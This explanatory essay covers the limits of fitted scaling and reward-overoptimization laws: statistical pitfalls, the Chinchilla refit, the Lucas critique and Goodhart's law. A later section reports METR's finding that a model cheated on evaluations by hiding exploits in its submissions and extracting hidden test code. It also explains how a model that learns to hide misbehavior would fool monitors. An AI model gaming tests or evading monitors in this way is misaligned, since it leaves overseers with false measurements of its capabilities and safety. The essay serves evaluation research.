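On logarithmic axes, the power law has an R² of 0.995 over the five measured sizes. Its error is at most a quarter of a percentage point, while a test with 1,000 questions per model has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.9 points. The developer would need tens of thousands of questions per model to tell the power law from the true curve. Yet the power law implies that a model about 95,000 times the size of the smallest one would give unsafe answers less than 1 percent of the time, when in fact the rate would not fall below 1 percent at any model size.

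An ordinary 95 percent interval doesn't help, because it assumes that the functional form is right. Calculated from the scatter of the five points, it runs from about 0.5 to 0.8 percent at the largest size in the table. The fitted exponent is also too low, at 0.20 instead of 0.30. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily understate exponents by a factor of more than two.

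### The Chinchilla coefficients

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. They used three methods, one of which fitted the curve

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The results are known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, after a model the team trained according to them.

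In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this fit. They recovered data for 245 training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's color. They excluded five outliers and repeated the published procedure on the rest.

| Coefficient | Published | Refitted | Standard error of refit |
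|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The published curve missed the recovered data systematically. It also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the other two methods implied about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The interval for the exponent relating the best model size to compute was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs.

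There were two causes. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which increases the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. This made the combined error so small that the program stopped before it found the best coefficients, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The same mistake kept the coefficients close to their starting values when the team refitted the curve to estimate its uncertainty, so the interval was about 50 times too narrow.

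The refitted curve implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the analysis in several ways and also found that the practical advice held. A developer who needed only the ratio could therefore rely on the original paper's main conclusion, but anyone who built a theory on the published exponents was using incorrect values.

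### How a fit goes wrong

Many fits use too little data. *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed 51 papers. Those that reported the number of data points used between four and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. With very few points, the error estimate is also unreliable. The bootstrap, a common method, draws new samples from the existing points and refits the curve to each. With three points there are only four possible straight lines, one through each pair and one fitted to all three, so the spread of the results is a poor measure of the error. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls such an estimate "essentially degenerate".

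When there are few data points, researchers can also find a form that fits simply by trying several. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compared four forms using a version of the Akaike criterion and chose a curve with a bend for the amount of data and a curve with a floor for model size. The criterion penalizes extra coefficients but not the number of forms tried, and the best of the four may still extrapolate badly. For preference data, √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well, which shows that a small data set may not be enough to choose between forms.

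Correlated coefficients are harder to notice, because a change in one can compensate for a change in another. The two Chinchilla fits have very different values of B, but at 10 billion tokens E + B/D^β is 2.275 with the published coefficients and 2.276 with the refitted ones, so data near that size would not show which set was better. At 10 trillion tokens, the sums are 1.77 and 1.85.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that this problem remains even when the fitting program works properly. In a synthetic example, two curves from the same family came within 1 percent of the lowest possible fitting error. At 300 times the largest training budget in the data, they differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four real data sets, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's result differed by factors of 14 to 146. Imperfect optimization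 partly explains these differences, since the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum.

Dropping runs can be reasonable, but it limits where the law applies. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of runs with similar compute. Including them still didn't support the published coefficients. But the refitted law performs badly on these runs, so it is unsuitable for models trained on so few tokens per parameter.

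The range of runs used in a fit can determine the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. When *(Mis)Fitting* used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio for large budgets was below 18, and when it used only runs with at least 22, the ratio was above 22. The starting point of the search also matters. Starting from Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients nearly reproduced their law, although a wider search found a better fit. For Gao and colleagues' overoptimization laws, the survey lists a validation but no fitting method, error measure or starting values, so nobody can check for such effects from their paper alone.

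### When the trend itself changes

The relationship can also change beyond the measured range, as when a sum of power laws bends upward. Such changes are common in benchmark scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that predicted scores from loss. Only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

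A trend in one project did not always appear in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in one project but followed a clean curve in a second, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and acknowledge that better methods may make these predictions reliable.

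*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) gives one reason for the irregularity. A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent and the most likely wrong answer 35 percent. If a larger model gives them 45 and 50 percent, it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

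*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with equal loss have similar capabilities if the training data stay the same, so loss is a better guide under that condition. But most alignment measures, such as win rates and hack rates, resemble benchmark scores more than loss, so the 39 percent figure is the more relevant warning.

A more flexible form can describe a changing trend. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues proposed smoothly broken power laws in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, and reported considerably more accurate extrapolations than with earlier forms. The version used in the materials study can be written as

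L = (c/X)^α₁ × (1 + X/c)^(α₁ − α₂)

where X is the amount of data and c is the point where the trend bends. Well below c, the exponent is α₁, and well above it, the exponent is α₂. If the largest measured X is a hundredth of c and the exponents differ by 0.2, the second factor is only 1.002. Even precise measurements would then contain almost no information about the coming bend. The form is therefore most useful once the bend has started to appear in the data.

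### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to fit the curve to smaller runs and test it on larger ones. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes such held-out points in every plot, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law passed a test of this kind. But the test can't show whether a law holds beyond the largest run tested. In the earlier example, a power law fitted to the four smallest models predicts an unsafe rate of 3.8 percent for the fifth, and the actual rate is 4.0 percent. The law would pass the test, but its prediction for a much larger model would still be wrong.

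*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for patterns in the residuals, the gaps between the data and the curve. In the example, the actual rates are above the curve at both ends and below it in the middle, which suggests that the curve is missing a floor. The developer would see this pattern only if the measurements were precise enough. Another check is to remove the largest runs one at a time. The online tool *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers do this for one set of experiments. As they remove runs, the predictions get worse until the fit collapses.

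Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing a curve after they know the result. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters, and that the model achieved a lower loss. The published prediction lets readers see the error, whether the actual loss is higher or lower. But even an exact prediction would not rule out other curves that predicted nearly the same loss, or show that benchmark scores are equally predictable.

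Researchers can also report the range of predictions from curves that fit the data well. Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm divides the possible coefficients into regions, discards regions that cannot contain a good fit, and finds the highest and lowest predictions among the rest. Each limit took less than a minute to calculate for a curve with three coefficients, but the calculation for the five-coefficient Chinchilla form exceeded their computing budget at a strict enough tolerance. The method also covers only one functional form at a time and does not account for random differences between training runs.

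A developer can include uncertainty about the form by repeating the calculation for several forms and reporting the whole range. In the example, the power law and the curve with a floor would give a range of at least 0.6 to 2.1 percent at a million times the smallest size. This is wider than an interval of 0.5 to 0.8 percent, but it contains the actual rate. It would not contain that rate if the developer had not considered a floor.

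### What a framework gives up for a number

Biologists had a similar debate long before AI scaling laws. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that a manageable model cannot maximize generality, realism and precision together. Some biologists gave up generality to make precise predictions about particular species. Others gave up realism and worked with simple, general equations. Levins preferred to give up precision. He used models that assume only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so they predict only inequalities.

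Goodhart's law makes an inequality claim of this kind. The fitted overoptimization laws replace it with precise curves, which are less general because they are fitted to particular models, prompts and judges. The regressional identity stays general only by assuming normal distributions, which makes it somewhat less realistic.

Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that the three properties cannot always vary independently, so the trade-off is not necessary. Levins replied that he had described tendencies in how scientists build models, not a complete classification of models. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, also argues that the objection fails. For scaling laws, it is enough that the trade-off is a tendency. More data can make a law both more precise and more general, but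 a researcher with five models usually has to choose between precision and generality.

Levins's own remedy was to study the same problem with several models that make different simplifications, and to trust the results they share. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He contrasted such results with one from the standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

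where x is the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. One can derive from this equation that faster-growing species have smaller average populations, because they also crash faster when they exceed K. But if predators remove a fixed fraction p of the population per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r. Adding one plausible term reverses the conclusion, so Levins did not accept it as a biological fact.

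## What happens to a fitted relation when someone acts on it

Levins's conclusion about population growth reversed when the equation included predators. A fitted relation can also change because someone relies on it. Goodhart's original remark was about this problem, and it applies to fitted laws as well as the proxies they describe.

### Monetary targets in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to target the money supply. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that had become targets. Goodhart said that a statistical relationship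 "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control.

Goodhart meant his law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Part of the pattern he described may be regressional Goodhart. The measure with the most stable record was probably stable partly by luck, so it will tend to look less stable afterwards even if nobody reacts to the policy. Goodhart's account does not separate this from the effects of control.

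### Structural and reduced-form relations

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave a theoretical reason, now known as the Lucas critique, for such failures. People decide partly by predicting what will happen, and a new policy changes what they should predict. A coefficient fitted to their past decisions may therefore change with the policy.

One of his examples concerns whether a government can permanently raise output by accepting more inflation. When the price of a firm's product rises, the firm cannot immediately tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. Unexpected inflation therefore leads firms to produce more. With made-up numbers, a simple version is

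output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 percent for years and firms expect it to stay there. The data will then follow

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

An economist who fits this second equation will find that it forecasts well, and may advise the government that 6 percent inflation would raise output by 2 percent. Output does rise by 2 percent in the first year, but once firms expect 6 percent inflation, the gain disappears and the intercept of the fitted equation changes from −1 to −3.

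The first equation is a structural relation, which describes how firms respond and still holds after the policy change. The second is a reduced-form relation, which describes how two quantities move together under one policy. Its intercept, which looked like a constant of the economy, was −0.5 times whatever inflation firms expected.

A relation can be structural for one intervention and not for another. In Lucas's model, the slope is the share of price variance that is specific to individual products, a ratio of variances like the one in the regressional identity. If product-specific and general price changes have equal variance, the slope is 0.5. If an erratic policy quadruples the variance of general price changes, firms learn less from a rise in their own price, and the slope falls to 0.2. The first equation therefore still holds after a change in average inflation, but not after a change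 in its volatility.

The resulting errors can go in either direction. Two other economists had estimated how much a tax credit would increase investment, assuming firms expected it to be permanent. In a simplified model, Lucas calculated that a credit known to be temporary, available for one year on average and then withdrawn for five, could have about 4.5 times the effect, because firms would hurry to invest while it lasted.

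Lucas argued that good short-term forecasts do not show that a model can compare policies. He proposed instead estimating how the model's coefficients depend on policy. He thought this was feasible only for policies that follow stable, publicly understood rules, because people's responses to improvised policies are unpredictable.

### Using the overoptimization law for control

A developer who stops training at the predicted peak is using the overoptimization law for control. The law has an advantage over the monetary relationships because its data came from experiments, in which Gao and colleagues set the number of samples and measured the result. The starting policy and the reward model were fixed, so neither could change in anticipation of when a developer would stop. Choosing n = 147 because the law recommends it has the same effect as choosing it at random, so the best-of-n law should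 still hold when used this way, as long as the prompts and models stay the same.

Stopping reinforcement learning early is nearly as safe. An interrupted run produces the same policy that a longer run would have had at that step. But if the developer plans a shorter run from the start, the learning rate may follow a different schedule, which may change the whole course of training.

Other interventions change the training process itself. In the original experiments, adding a KL penalty left the curve of gold reward unchanged. This is the best evidence that the curve can survive such a change, though the result may depend on the training settings. Later evidence is less favorable. When Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model between rounds, the curve improved from round to round, so the old coefficients no longer applied. With some of Coste and colleagues' ensembles, gold scores leveled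 off without falling, which neither law describes. However, Deng and colleagues used SimHack's predictions to choose training orders, and reward hacking began later under those orders.

Choosing reward models by their fitted β carries a different risk. Suppose a developer estimates β for ten reward models. The true values average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation. The lowest estimate will be about 0.156 on average. By the regressional identity, only half of that advantage is real, so the chosen model's true β will average about 0.178. If α is 0.6 for every model, the reinforcement learning law gives these results:

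| | Using the estimated β | Using the true β |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 290 nats | 114 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gain at 290 nats | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The developer expects a gain of 2.7 and gets 1.6, less than the 1.9 available from stopping at the true peak. In this example, the law is exactly right and nothing has reacted to the decision. Refitting β on new data from the chosen model would remove most of the error.

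Refitting would not help if the developer also changed how reward models are trained in order to lower β, which measures robustness as judged by the gold model. Training could lower β by making the reward model reproduce the gold model's mistakes, without making it any more robust as judged by people. The relation between the two kinds of robustness would be reduced-form and would depend on nobody having trained reward models to score well on robustness as judged by the gold model.

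Lucas's remedy would be to measure how α and β change with each decision a developer might make. The trend of β with reward-model size is a start but covers only one such decision.

### Models that can exploit the measurement

In these examples, only the developer acts on the fitted relation, but in adversarial Goodhart the policy does too. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for this, but suggest that adversarial effects may cause phase changes, abrupt shifts in behavior that break the earlier trends.

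The average KL divergence may not reveal such a change. Suppose a policy learns to exploit the reward model on one prompt in 10,000 and behaves as before on all others. If its answers to that prompt are 20 nats from the starting policy's, the average over all prompts is only 0.002 nats, so d is about 0.045. The law would correctly predict that average gold reward hardly changes, but a developer who relied on it would miss the exploit. That might matter a great deal if the rare prompt was a request to run code on a company's servers.

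A report by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a case in which a model's behavior undermined a fitted measurement. In June, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

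To estimate a time horizon, METR runs a model on tasks of many lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. One way to write this curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon and s is the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent.

A made-up example with two task lengths shows why the treatment of cheating matters so much. In it, a model succeeds without cheating on 90 percent of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 40 percent of attempts, cheats in 30 percent and fails in 30 percent. The table compares the horizons fitted to these numbers with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

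| Treatment of cheating | Success on 16-hour tasks, example | Fitted horizon, example | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 10 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempt | 57% | 24 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 70% | 91 hours | Over 270 hours |

In the example, reclassifying 30 percent of the long attempts as successes multiplies the horizon by nine, because the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50 percent far beyond the longest task. METR likewise says that 270 hours is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

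Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, assumes that the model would never have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it always would have. Discarding the attempts assumes that, without cheating, they would have succeeded as often as the other attempts at the same task. This also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Even the lowest estimate could be too high, because any undetected cheating counts as success.

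METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, compared with nearly 900 times for the 71-hour estimate. The choice of treatment can also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is close to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and below Claude Mythos's.

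Time horizons rely on a reduced-form relation between passing a test and being able to do the work. That relation held well enough while models passed mainly by doing the task. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so they can change the estimated horizon without a change in capability. The exploits METR describes targeted individual tasks, and METR does not claim that the model was trying to reach a particular horizon. METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on long-term trends.

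The same difficulty affects measurements of misbehavior. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to hide it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs and monitors catch 80 percent of those cases, so the detected rate is 8 percent. If further training lowers the true rate to 9 percent but also lowers the share caught to 20 percent, the detected rate falls to 1.8 percent. A curve fitted to detected cases would show a large improvement, although the model misbehaves almost as often as before. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

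### Robust concepts and local measurements

Researchers disagree about how much fitted coefficients can contribute to alignment. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* argues that alignment depends on first answering basic questions, such as what it means for part of the world to optimize something. Wentworth looks for "True Names", mathematical definitions that still capture the intended concept under strong optimization. On this view, a developer can at best use the fitted coefficients of a flawed proxy to decide when to stop optimizing the proxy, but the coefficients do not provide a goal that a more capable system could safely pursue.

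His example of a robust definition is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose a developer wants a system's output to reveal nothing about a secret number, x, that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If the developer rewards zero correlation with x, the system can output x², which has zero correlation with x but still reveals whether x is zero. That is about 0.92 bits of information. If the mutual information is zero, nobody can learn anything about x from the output, however capable the system is.

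Correlation is defined as precisely as mutual information, so precision alone does not make a definition robust. A robust definition also has to be measured. Calculating mutual information exactly requires the full probability distribution. An estimate from samples is another proxy, and a system might exploit it by hiding information in patterns the estimator misses.

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi warns against turning an idea into mathematics too early, because researchers can become attached to an improvised definition and study its properties without checking that it still matches the original idea. He says he made this mistake when he tried to define goal-directedness. He suggests starting from a specific application, building several toy models that contradict one another, and imagining that a definition has failed and looking for the reason. By contrast, he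 thinks philosophers and most social scientists should build more mathematical models.

Shimi was writing about definitions, but fitted curves carry the same risk. A researcher can spend years refining the estimate of β without asking whether gold reward still represents what people want. His remedies still leave room for experiments. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) argues that conceptual work alone would give researchers a good abstract understanding but no way to put it into practice in time. If they did only experimental work, they would lack principles for steering the systems they can build.

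The engineering case for local measurements is that a number can be useful without being exact or universal. A commenter under *Why Agent Foundations?* points out that engineers work with tolerances and plan for a realistic rate of hardware failure, rather than assuming they know the hardware perfectly.

One can calculate such a tolerance for the best-of-n law. Suppose a developer stops at the predicted peak, α is correct, and x is the true β divided by the estimated one. The share of the best possible gain that the developer gets is

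1 − (1 − x)²

The developer still gets 96 percent of the best possible gain if β is 20 percent higher than estimated, and 75 percent if it is half the estimate. A developer can therefore still make good decisions using a coefficient that changes somewhat from one project to the next, especially if they check a sample of answers with a trusted judge and refit the curve when the results drift.

But if the true β is twice the estimate, the whole gain disappears. To rely on the tolerance, a developer needs some limit on how far β can move. Repeating the experiment with different prompts or random seeds can suggest a limit for ordinary variation. Gao and colleagues left adversarial effects to future work, so their data don't provide a limit for a model that can manipulate its reward model.
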